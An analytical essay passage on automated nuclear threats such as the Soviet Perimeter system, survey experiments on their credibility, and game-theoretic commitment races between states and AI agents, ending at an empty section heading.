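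None of these experiments varied assurance by itself. A direct test of Schelling's condition would keep the demand, the harm and the credibility of the threat fixed, and change only whether the target could trust the other side to stop once its demand was met. Researchers could add an inspector who verified that the threatening state had withdrawn its forces, or a penalty for attacking after the target had complied. If models then complied more often, their refusals in Payne's crises would look more like a sensible response to threats that gave no assurance that complying would help.

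## Threats handed over to machines

Some threats fail because carrying them out would ruin the state that made them. A government that threatens nuclear war over a port will probably back down if its rival refuses, since losing a port is better than losing its cities. Schelling's solution was to give up the ability to back down, which political scientists call tying hands. An automated commitment, which a machine carries out once a stated trigger occurs, is the most complete way to do this.

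### How giving up a choice can help

Suppose A demands a concession that is worth 30 to both sides. If B refuses and A strikes, B loses 100 and A loses 200 from B's retaliation. If A backs down, it loses 10 from embarrassment. A would therefore back down, and B refuses because it knows this.

A could change the outcome by acting in this order:

1. A builds a system that will strike unless B concedes by Friday, and removes its own ability to stop it.
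2. A shows B that the system is running and what will set it off.
3. A leaves B enough time to concede.

B now has the last chance to prevent the strike. It can lose 30 by conceding or 100 by refusing, so it concedes. A gains 30 and avoids a war in which it would have lost 200. If A had kept the system secret, B would not have conceded and the war would have happened.

A could also stake its reputation by making the threat in public. Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking such a promise an audience cost. If this damage raised A's loss from backing down to 60, up from 10, A would still back down rather than strike and lose 200. The promise would be enough only if A lost less than 60 by striking, so reputation can support a threat that would hurt A moderately to carry out, but not a suicidal one.

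Sinking costs, by contrast, can show that A cares about the dispute but gives A no new reason to strike. If A spends 40 on moving troops before the crisis, the money is gone whatever A does next, and A still has to choose between losing 10 and losing 200. Real mobilizations often both sink costs and tie hands, because troops near the border also make it easier to fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) concludes that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs when they can, even though tying hands makes war more likely.

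In the introduction to a book on the subject, Reiter (2025) traces the idea of an automatic threat to Schelling's advice that a state wanting the most credible threat should leave itself almost no say in whether to carry it out. Stanley Kubrick consulted Schelling for *Dr. Strangelove*, his 1964 film about a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can switch off. Schelling also thought automatic threats could benefit both sides. In a passage quoted in the online defense magazine War on the Rocks, he argued that the more automatic a response is, the less reason an enemy has to test it in a long and dangerous war of nerves.

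### What the Soviet Union built

The closest real system is Perimeter, which people in the West often call the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that Perimeter is strictly one of many channels for sending a launch order, while "Dead Hand" has come to mean the whole Soviet method for retaliating after a nuclear attack. That method worked as follows:

1. When early-warning systems detected an attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which enabled reserve command posts to send a launch order.
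2. The command posts then waited for the order itself.
3. If they lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, officers there could issue the order themselves.
4. Special command missiles would fly across the country and broadcast the order. Any silo-based missiles that had survived would launch without their crews doing anything.

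The system was therefore semi-automatic. Machines checked the conditions and passed on the order, but the decision moved to officers in a bunker. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, says there were three.

Early accounts made the Soviet launch system sound more automatic than it was. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, told the American public about a test on November 13, 1984. A command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off and flew toward the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence had tracked both launches without recognizing their purpose. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automated. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, Blair's source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, later clarified that people in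 a protected command post still made the final decision.

The United States also feared losing its leaders. Blair (2014) notes that several presidents responded by giving generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons, which Soviet leaders found unacceptable because their system kept control at the top.

Perimeter was also a poor example of tying hands, since the Soviet Union did not advertise it. In Kubrick's film, the doomsday machine fails to deter anyone for the same reason. Soviet officials did discuss a version closer to Schelling's idea. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defense industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic in a crisis and officially told the adversary it had done so. The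 memorandum shows that the Soviet Union had not adopted the proposal.

Russia's current capability is less clear. In September 2026, the Sunday Times, Danwatch and the Dossier Center published an investigation of a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Russia has greatly expanded and modernized the site, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Podvig objects to the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system has an "automated" mode and an "automatic" one, in which no officer would need to approve the launch. According to Podvig, that capability already existed in the 1980s. Khalin's statement does not show that Russia uses the automatic mode.

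Podvig also doubts that it matters much whether a person or a machine acts inside the bunker, because an officer ordered to turn a key when a red light comes on does little more than a wire would. He worries more about the earlier step, when people assess the warning data and issue the preliminary command. The Soviet rocket forces' command center once sent that command by mistake, and only one missile division followed the procedure. The others recognized the error, but a machine following the same rules might not have.

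Reiter thinks the Soviet reluctance is typical. He argues that governments avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to stay out. In a later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025), he concludes that no state has ever given a computer the power to start a war, not even the Soviet Union with Perimeter. If he is right, no historical case can show whether an automated threat works.

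### Asking voters and members of parliament

The survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) use a scenario set in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ends. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

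In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders, and in the automated version the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

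Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times and registered their predictions in advance. This table shows what changed when the threat was automated:

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 points | Higher | Up more than 13 points |
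| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 UK members of parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when he kept control of it. Yet 42 to 47 percent supported crossing the line, depending on the version, so neither threat came close to producing a consensus against it.

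The first study probably made the automated threat more effective by telling people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second study because a real system might well have an override, and they dropped the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. People still found the automated threat more credible. The difference in their willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

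The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They saw both versions in random order, with the wording from the second study. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent for both, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can reason with, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that backing down from something so new would be easier to explain to voters.

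The nine-point gap could also be due to chance, since it amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs. If automation had no effect, a gap this large would appear about 2 percent of the time on a single question, and roughly 6 percent of the time on at least one of three independent questions. The result is decent evidence that automation can influence politicians, but it needs to be replicated.

An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also reports that MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised it to 38.5 percent, and an automated one raised it to 39.1 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from making the threat explicit rather than automating it.

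Explicit threats also provoked more hostility than the vague warning. The public saw Russia as more threatening, and was more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to strengthen all three reactions, but it had no significant effect on any of them. They think the explicit threat had already moved opinion about as far as it would go. If so, a state that has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat would provoke little additional hostility by automating it.

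### Danger to a target that complies

A target should yield to a threat when the added safety justifies the concession. By that standard, automating the threat should not have made it more effective. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO intervened, but it raised the perceived chance of use by mistake by more than 13 points even if NATO stayed out, so staying out looked no more protective than it did without automation. Among MPs, staying out reduced the perceived danger by 12.2 points when Putin kept control (38.5 minus 26.3) and by 10.9 points when a machine had it (39.1 minus 28.2). Schwartz and Horowitz did not design their questions for this subtraction, and the small difference among MPs could easily be chance. Still, a greater gain in safety from yielding cannot explain why MPs backed down more.

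Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might push a target to give in. That fear is a reason to give in only if doing so gets the machine switched off. Suppose a running system has a 1 percent chance each year of striking B by mistake, and B would lose 10,000 in the strike. B's expected loss from accidents is 100 a year, more than three times the 30 that A is demanding. B would concede 30 to have the system switched off, but if A leaves it running, B has conceded the 30 and is still in danger. A has a motive to leave it running, since a threat that worked once could support another demand.

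A careful state in B's position would therefore concede only in return for a verified shutdown. If it could not get one, it might look for a way to sabotage the system instead.

### Proving that nobody can stop it

The survey respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to find this out for itself, and its rival would have trouble helping even if it wanted to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state is very unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

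That fear is reasonable. *Out of the Loop* describes wargames in which many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* adds that Dr. Strangelove's reasoning assumes highly reliable computers, which hackers could undermine. If B thought it could disable A's system, it would have less reason to concede.

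A state also has a reason to bluff. If automated threats get concessions, the easiest approach is to announce a system, collect the concessions and never build it. The rival knows this, so the announcement alone does little to make the threat credible.

The bluff does not have to be very convincing, though. In the earlier case, B would lose 30 by conceding and 100 in a strike. Suppose, ignoring accidents, that B thinks A's leaders would strike 5 percent of the time if the choice were theirs, while a working machine would strike 95 percent of the time. B should then concede if it sees more than about a 28 percent chance that the machine is real. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise say that a target may consider backing down if it thinks there is a reasonable chance that the claim is true.

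A secret override weakens the threat more. If B thinks that A can stop the machine and would do so four times out of five, the chance of a strike after a refusal is at most 19 percent. B should then refuse even if it is certain that the machine exists. Every leader who installs such a system has a strong reason to keep an override, since it limits the harm if the threat fails. A would do best with a machine that it can stop but that B thinks nobody can. B, which originally doubted that A would choose to strike, therefore has to doubt that A gave up the choice.

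A state cannot prove through a demonstration that its officials have no way to stop an automated launch. It could invite observers to watch a test like the one the Soviet Union held in secret in 1984, in which a sensor signal set off a missile without a warhead. But the test would prove only that the machine can launch. Inspecting the code would not be enough either, because someone could cut a cable or install new software after the inspectors left.

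Schwartz and Horowitz list several kinds of weaker evidence that a leader has handed a threat over to a machine. A leader who announces the system in public risks being caught lying, and a private message to the target can also be credible. Intelligence services may intercept orders or recruit someone who works on the system. The claim is also more believable from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocrat who does not trust his own army. This evidence mostly helps show whether a leader would take such a risk, and is less useful for judging whether he kept a way to back out.

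Advances in AI mean that few people would now doubt that a major power could build an automated launch system, but they do not make it easier to prove that the system is switched on or that nobody can override it. A machine-learning system may even be harder to verify than the fixed rules of the Dead Hand, because outsiders who had the program could still struggle to predict when it would launch.

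### Trade, cyberattacks and conventional weapons

These experiments tested only nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make conventional threats more credible, but leave the question to future research. There is no comparable evidence on economic or cyber threats, so what follows relies mostly on the theory.

Tying its own hands helps a state most when it would otherwise refuse to carry out its threat. If A would lose 5 by imposing a tariff and 10 by backing down, it will impose the tariff anyway, and automating the tariff adds little. Governments should also be more willing to automate a tariff than a war, because a mistaken tariff does less damage and they can reverse it. Reiter accepts that people tie their hands more readily when inflexibility is less dangerous. States may therefore be most willing to automate threats where automation adds the least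 credibility.

Economic threats could still be an exception when exporters or voters might pressure a government to back down. A government expecting this could pass a law raising tariffs on a fixed date unless the other side met a stated condition. Anyone could read the law, so the target could check the commitment without learning a military secret. The legislature could repeal it, but only in public and with some delay.

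Cyber threats are harder to prove because B can fix the flaw A plans to exploit once A reveals it. Without that proof, B has to take A's word. The closest literature is about giving advance permission to people rather than machines. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) compares nuclear and cyber conflict as settings for giving lower commanders authority to act under carefully prescribed conditions. Policymakers considered this for nuclear war partly because of the need for speed. Responding in time helps with defense, but that does not show that an automated cyber threat would win concessions.

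Automated conventional forces fall in between. A could program drones to attack any ship that crossed a line, and B could test the system by sending an empty boat. That is a much safer way to learn whether a threat is real than anything available in a nuclear crisis. But B could also use the boat to find weaknesses in the system, so A might not respond to it in order to hide them.

### The case for automatic retaliation

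The best-known argument for automating nuclear weapons is about response time, not winning concessions. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) worried that an American president would soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles take about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave the president six minutes. An enemy might be tempted to attack if it expected to destroy the American leadership before they could order a response.

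They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it. They also considered building forces that could better survive a first strike, attacking first on strong warning, and placing missiles near an adversary to put it under the same time pressure and push it toward arms control. They acknowledged that AI has many failures and that every option is risky. After mostly critical reactions, Lowther (2019) said in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the argument had been far more nuanced than its title.

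Michael Horowitz, who later ran the survey experiments with Schwartz, raised several objections with Field. No country has fought a nuclear missile war, so developers would have to train the system on simulated data. People also tend to trust automated warnings too much. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and someone used to trusting a machine might not have. Horowitz's main point was that a country whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to respond within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin answer that relying on a second strike means accepting that many Americans will already have died in the first.

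Perimeter is a better argument for automation than Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* reports Yarynich's view that Perimeter also protected against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the leadership died. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and nobody would launch. Lowther and McGiffin's system would lose this advantage because it would act on its assessment of incoming weapons before they landed.

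Automatic retaliation also depends less on assurance, because the other side can comply just by not attacking. In the Estonia scenario, by contrast, NATO would have to abandon an ally and then trust Russia to stop there.

### Making automated threats less attractive

Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building automated launch systems and propose several ways to discourage them. Governments could announce that they will impose sanctions on any state they find developing one. The threat of sanctions could work particularly well against a state that wants to use its system for coercion, because that state has to tell its target about the system and so provides evidence against itself. It would also make bluffing riskier, since a state could face sanctions for a system it never built.

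They also recommend that nuclear states make their forces more likely to survive a first strike. A government that knows it can still retaliate has less reason to build a dead hand for defense. This would do less to dissuade a state that wants a dead hand to help it win territory. In the Estonia scenario, for example, Russia has a large arsenal and aims to keep NATO out.

Schwartz and Horowitz favor a binding treaty against automated launch that each member would also write into its domestic law. They concede that verifying it might be impossible, for much the same reasons that an automated threat is hard to prove. A treaty could still make states face greater consequences for announcing such a system. It would go further than the existing pledges of human control. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes one that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden made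 in November 2024, but Russia has made no such pledge.

*Out of the Loop* advises NATO to rehearse its response before a crisis. Officials could decide what evidence would convince them that a system was real, and what proof of a shutdown they would demand before conceding anything. The paper also suggests that leaders of a threatened state could publicly declare that they will not give in to nuclear threats. That might discourage a rival that has not yet switched its machine on, but if it already has, the two sides would be committed to incompatible positions.

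## Races to commit first

In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does, so that only the other can still back down. A state that publicly swears never to give in to threats is using the same tactic as a rival that automates its threat. If one side clearly commits first, the other usually gives way, but if both commit before either notices the other's commitment, no deal can satisfy them both.

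Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the tactic with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants the house for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. A higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather not buy. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

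Schelling then imagined a place where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says them first, along with a price, wins. But if the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer while the other's is still in the mail. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that advanced AI systems could fall into the same trap. He considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, however malicious, unless it expects that giving in will invite many more threats. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to any agent that learns of the commitment. Each agent has a reason to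 commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to demand or learned what others will accept.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that correctly predicts a rival's commitment is in much the same position as one that has read it. If a state's AI simulator forecast that a rival would never back down, the state might concede, so the rival would benefit from being predictably stubborn.

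Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and said he was not certain that the problem was big. By 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

### A race in numbers

Two states, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 100. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If only one commits, it gets 80 and the other settles for 20. If both commit, the talks collapse and each gets 0.

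If B commits with probability *q*, A expects 80 × (1 − *q*) from committing and 20 × *q* + 50 × (1 − *q*) from staying flexible. The two are equal when *q* is 0.6. A would always commit if B committed less often than that, and never if B committed more often. B faces the same choice, so neither can gain by changing its strategy when each commits 60 percent of the time. Both then commit 36 percent of the time, and each expects 32, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

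Two lopsided outcomes are also stable. If everyone knows that A always commits, B does best by never committing, and the same holds with the roles swapped. Nobody collides in these cases, but each state wants to be the one with the reputation for committing.

A collision could also do damage beyond the loss of the deal, which changes how often the two sides risk it:

| Extra loss to each side in a collision | How often each commits | How often they collide | What each expects |
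|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 40 | 33% | 11% | 40 |
| 400 | 7% | 0.4% | 48 |

In this game, both sides do better on average when collisions are more destructive, because each side then commits much less often. This depends on both sides judging the danger correctly. If each side lost 400 in a collision but both still committed a third of the time, each would end up with nothing on average.

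### Commitments that may not hold

In the game, a state that commits can never back out. Real governments are often unsure whether they could, and economists have studied how this uncertainty affects bargaining. Vincent Crawford built the first formal model in 1982. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns whether it would lose nothing by backing down or more than the whole prize, then decides whether to stick or give in. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reworked this model and found that deadlock is always possible, and unavoidable if each side has less than a 50% chance of being unable to back down.

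It may seem odd that weak commitments guarantee some deadlock. Imagine that each side's demand has a 30 percent chance of sticking, and that they split the prize evenly if neither does. If B makes a modest demand for 50, A can do the same and be sure of 50. But A could demand everything instead:

- 21 percent of the time, A's demand sticks and B's does not, so A gets 100.
- 70 percent of the time, A's demand does not stick, and A gets 50.
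- 9 percent of the time, both demands stick, and A gets nothing.

If A demands everything from a modest opponent, it gets 56 on average, so it does. B reasons the same way. When both demand everything, they deadlock 9 percent of the time and each expects 45.5, less than if both had been modest. If the chance of a commitment sticking were above one half, demanding everything from a modest opponent would bring less than a modest demand.

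Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that even a small cost of making a commitment can make matters worse. If B demands only half, A gains nothing by committing to the other half, so it avoids the cost by staying flexible. But B then does better by demanding everything, and A's best response is to demand everything too. In their model, as long as a commitment attempt can fail, both sides demand the whole prize and deadlock whenever both demands stick. They deadlock in 9 percent of cases if each demand sticks 30 percent of the time, and in 81 percent if each sticks 90 percent of the time. In a 2022 review of this research, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen says the key finding is that such commitments may make waste unavoidable.

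Dutta found more hopeful conditions. In one version of his model, backing down can cost anything from nothing to more than the prize, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. An excessive demand can then backfire, because the more A demands, the less B gets by conceding and the more likely B is to stand firm. If both sides face the same uncertain cost, they never deadlock.

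His example is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither knew beforehand which side the public would take. Once rallies and opinion polls showed massive support for Hazare, everyone could see that he had more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way.

Automated threats do not fit these conditions well. Either someone can stop the machine or nobody can, and only its owner knows which. This is closer to Crawford's model, where deadlock is hard to avoid.

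In laboratory experiments, people have done better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some games the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most committed to about half or slightly more. When both players could commit at the same time, responders stayed even closer to half. In later rounds, pairs in the games with commitments lost almost none of the money, while pairs in the games without them still lost a significant amount to refusals.

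Two strangers dividing 12 euros can easily settle on half each. Disputes between states rarely have such an obvious midpoint, so their commitments are more likely to conflict.

### Two fair rules that clash

In Kokotajlo's main example of a disaster, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. They discover this only when they meet years later, and they end up at war even though neither is greedy.

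A small example shows how this could happen. States A and B share a river that carries 100 units of water. Each unit is equally valuable to both, but B's canals can take no more than 40.

The Nash solution chooses the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. This gives A 60 and B 40, for a product of 2,400. Moving five units from B to A would reduce the product to 2,275. Moving water from A to B would not help B.

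The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. A could use all 100 units and B could use 40, so A gets about 71.4 and B about 28.6, or about 71.4 percent of each side's maximum.

If each state insists on the rule that favors it, A demands 71.4 units and B demands 40. The demands total 111.4, and each side sees the other as asking for 11.4 units too many. If each instead insisted on the rule that favors the other, 11.4 units would be left over.

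Bargaining theory does not settle which rule is right. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* supports a third, the Kalai solution, when the penalty for backing down is very high. In its simplest form, this rule gives both sides equal gains, which here would entitle B to its full 40. An AI adviser could work out all three answers instantly. But a government that asked for the fairest rule under which its own side did well would get a respectable argument for whatever it already wanted.

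### What makes a race worse

Two sides can make incompatible commitments when each commits before learning that the other has. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

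How fast states can commit matters mainly relative to how fast each can confirm whether the other has already committed. Suppose two states will each commit at a random moment in a 30-day crisis unless they first learn that the other has done so, and that confirming this takes three days. Both will commit if their moments fall within three days of each other, which happens 19 percent of the time. If AI shortened the crisis to six days while confirmation still took three, both would commit 75 percent of the time. If AI also made confirmation five times faster, the risk would return to 19 percent.

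AI seems likely to speed up making commitments more than verifying them. A model can draft an ultimatum in seconds, and an official can load new limits into an AI delegate almost as quickly. Proving to a rival that nobody can change those limits is much harder, for the same reasons that an automated nuclear threat is hard to prove.

Commitments also do more harm when they last. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, studied negotiators who take turns making offers and can commit to a minimum share at the start of each round. The commitments lapse if the round fails, as when delegations go home for new instructions. The side making the offer has no reason to commit, since doing so would only lower its payoff. The other side commits to the largest share that the proposer would concede rather than wait, and they reach a deal at once. If each round of delay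 cut the prize's value by 10 percent and talks could go on almost indefinitely, the first proposer would get about 47 percent of the prize and the other side about 53 percent.

The result changes when commitments can outlast a round. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) modeled commitments that last but may lapse at random, and talks turned into a war of attrition. Programmers can create either kind of commitment, since it is as easy to include an expiry date in a software delegate's instructions as to omit it. A state that expects its rival to wait for the expiry date will be tempted to omit it.

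Each side's information about the other also matters, but better information does not help everyone. Schelling noticed that a party may have the advantage if the other side knows that messages can't reach it, because then nothing the other side says can deter it from committing. He described a messenger sent with a final offer to a place so distant that no new instructions could arrive before the deadline. A government could do the same by giving an AI delegate fixed limits and then cutting off its own access to the system.

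If each side could see the other's commitments immediately, the two would no longer make incompatible commitments by accident, but the first to commit would get 80 and the second would have to accept 20. Better surveillance can therefore make a race safer while giving both states a stronger reason to commit first.

### Refusing unfair demands

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument reply that a state gains from committing first only if the slower side gives in. The slower side could instead refuse unfair demands often enough that making them brings no advantage. If B thinks 50 out of 100 is fair and A has committed to demanding 80, B can accept with a probability slightly below 62.5 percent. A then expects slightly less than 80 × 0.625 = 50, so it would have done better to ask for half. If A expects B to respond this way, it has no reason to race.

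However, B gets about 12.5 on average by following this policy, compared with 20 if it always gave in. If each side also lost 40 when talks collapsed, B would need to refuse only slightly more than one time in four, but its average would fall to about 5. Once A has committed, B would do better to give in that time, and A may expect it to.

B also has to know what is fair. In the river dispute, B thinks A deserves 60, so it would have to refuse A's demand for 71.4 about 16 percent of the time. A would see this as bullying and might apply the same policy to B.

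Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build would. The policy's leading advocate in that discussion also admitted he did not know how to turn it into a general theory of decision-making.

Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* offers some support. It finds that evolution favors players who insist on at least half when the size of the prize is certain, but that more flexible players tend to survive when it is uncertain. Governments seldom know exactly what a port or a treaty is worth, so they have reason to be flexible, and rivals can exploit that flexibility.

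### Choosing a demand without looking

Both sides could avoid hasty commitments by waiting until they know more. Kokotajlo argued that they would all gain by waiting, but that each would gain more by committing before the others.

A forum post about superintelligent AI, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), disputes this time pressure. It argues that a party mostly needs to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and can think for as long as it likes before doing either. The post recommends that each side use this time to find a demand likely to be compatible with the other's.

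The post also proposes a way to keep small errors from becoming disasters. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. They start with 50 each, and each destroys whatever the other holds above 49. Each then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51. This increases both shortfalls, so they destroy a little more, and so on until each has 47. The extra half-point penalty is meant to deter greed. Without it, a side could demand 70 in the hope that the other would give in, and would still keep 49 if the other resisted.

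A partial loss is much better than a war, but this rule destroys three points for every point of overlap. Two demands for 60 overlap by 20, so the rule destroys 60 points and leaves each side with 20. If A and B, both fair-minded, applied the rule to their river, their clashing demands would destroy about 34 of the 100 units.

The post's author soon had doubts. On April 13, 2025, he gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, because a party might accidentally imagine the other accurately while still choosing its demand. Three days later he described a potentially fatal flaw. A party could decide to yield to any opponent that had made itself completely immovable without knowing about this exception. The exception would save the party from some collisions, and it could not encourage anyone to become immovable, since it applies only to opponents that did not know about it. But if parties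 adopt such exceptions, opponents that blindly make themselves immovable win again, and the race resumes. He still thought the rule might stop a small overlap from escalating.

Not looking is the least realistic part of the plan for states, because a government would have to ignore its own intelligence services during a crisis and convince its rival that it was doing so.

### Making collisions less harmful

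The Center on Long-Term Risk favors safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the main examples, the parties make the same demands and are as willing to give way as before, but less damage results when their demands are incompatible. The parties do not have to agree on what is fair.

One method is to add a last round of negotiation. In the center's example, two AI systems bargain over the values of a successor, and one demands 50 percent while the other demands 80. Under their original programs, one of them then triggers a doomsday device. Under the revised programs, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but without the device.

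Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal. A party comes to care about a substitute target, and is as likely to give in to a threat against it as to a threat against what it originally valued. The other side has reason to threaten the substitute instead if it would lose less by carrying out that threat. For states, the nearest equivalent might be threatening an empty test site instead of a city. This would work only if the threatened government were just as willing to concede, and a government has no obvious way to make itself care that much about a test site.

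Making collisions less damaging can leave both sides worse off, because it weakens the deterrent to committing. Suppose the two sides in the earlier game agree on a change that leaves each with 10 after a collision instead of 0. If they still commit 60 percent of the time, each expects 35.6 instead of 32. But if they adjust to the weaker deterrent, each commits 75 percent of the time and expects only 27.5. Once they adjust, they gain from the change only if it leaves each with more than 32 after a collision.

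The center recognizes this danger, which resembles insured people taking more risks. It expects parties to join such a scheme only if joining does not encourage higher demands, and it is still working out what that requires. Surrogate goals may also work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a state that rushed to commit could lose the option. The center has also found current AI models mostly poor at reasoning about these schemes, so a government could not simply leave the design to its AI adviser.

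### Letting each side read the other's terms

The letters in Schelling's example crossed because neither party could read the other's before signing. Computer programs can avoid this if each reads the other's code before acting. For example, a program might cooperate only if the other program is identical to it. Two copies will then cooperate, and a different program can't exploit either of them.

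Making a demand conditional in this way is harder. An AI could commit to demanding 60 percent unless it verified that the other side had made an incompatible commitment. But the center points out that the other side might see this escape clause and demand more. To avoid that, the AI might go back to an unconditional demand.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends conditional commitments to cover the disclosure of private information. In its example, two countries are close to war over territory, and country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover which of two places is country 2's weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If it had to guess, it would lose 2.5 on average, so it would not attack.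 After an inspection it would attack and gain 10, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it demands more than a strong country 2 would accept, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 could reveal its secrets only to a program that already committed country 1 to accept an agreed settlement and leave the weak point alone. If country 1 used any other program, country 2 would disclose nothing and would punish country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support any efficient settlement that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under the punishment. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on mediators does not apply, because in this setting a side can stay silent but cannot lie about what it discloses.

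If two programs each wait for the other to cooperate, they could keep checking forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having both programs occasionally cooperate without checking, which leaves them slightly open to exploitation. A state would also have to prove that the program it shared controlled its behavior, and the code might reveal the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AI systems in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other. The environment would erase its contents if either copy tried to pass on something the other side had refused to disclose.

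They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough. AI systems trained separately by different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments. Even with full transparency, A and B could disagree about which settlement to write into the programs. If A's program will accept only 71.4 units of the river and B's will accept only 40, reading the code will show them the clash but not resolve it.

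### How well the argument fits states

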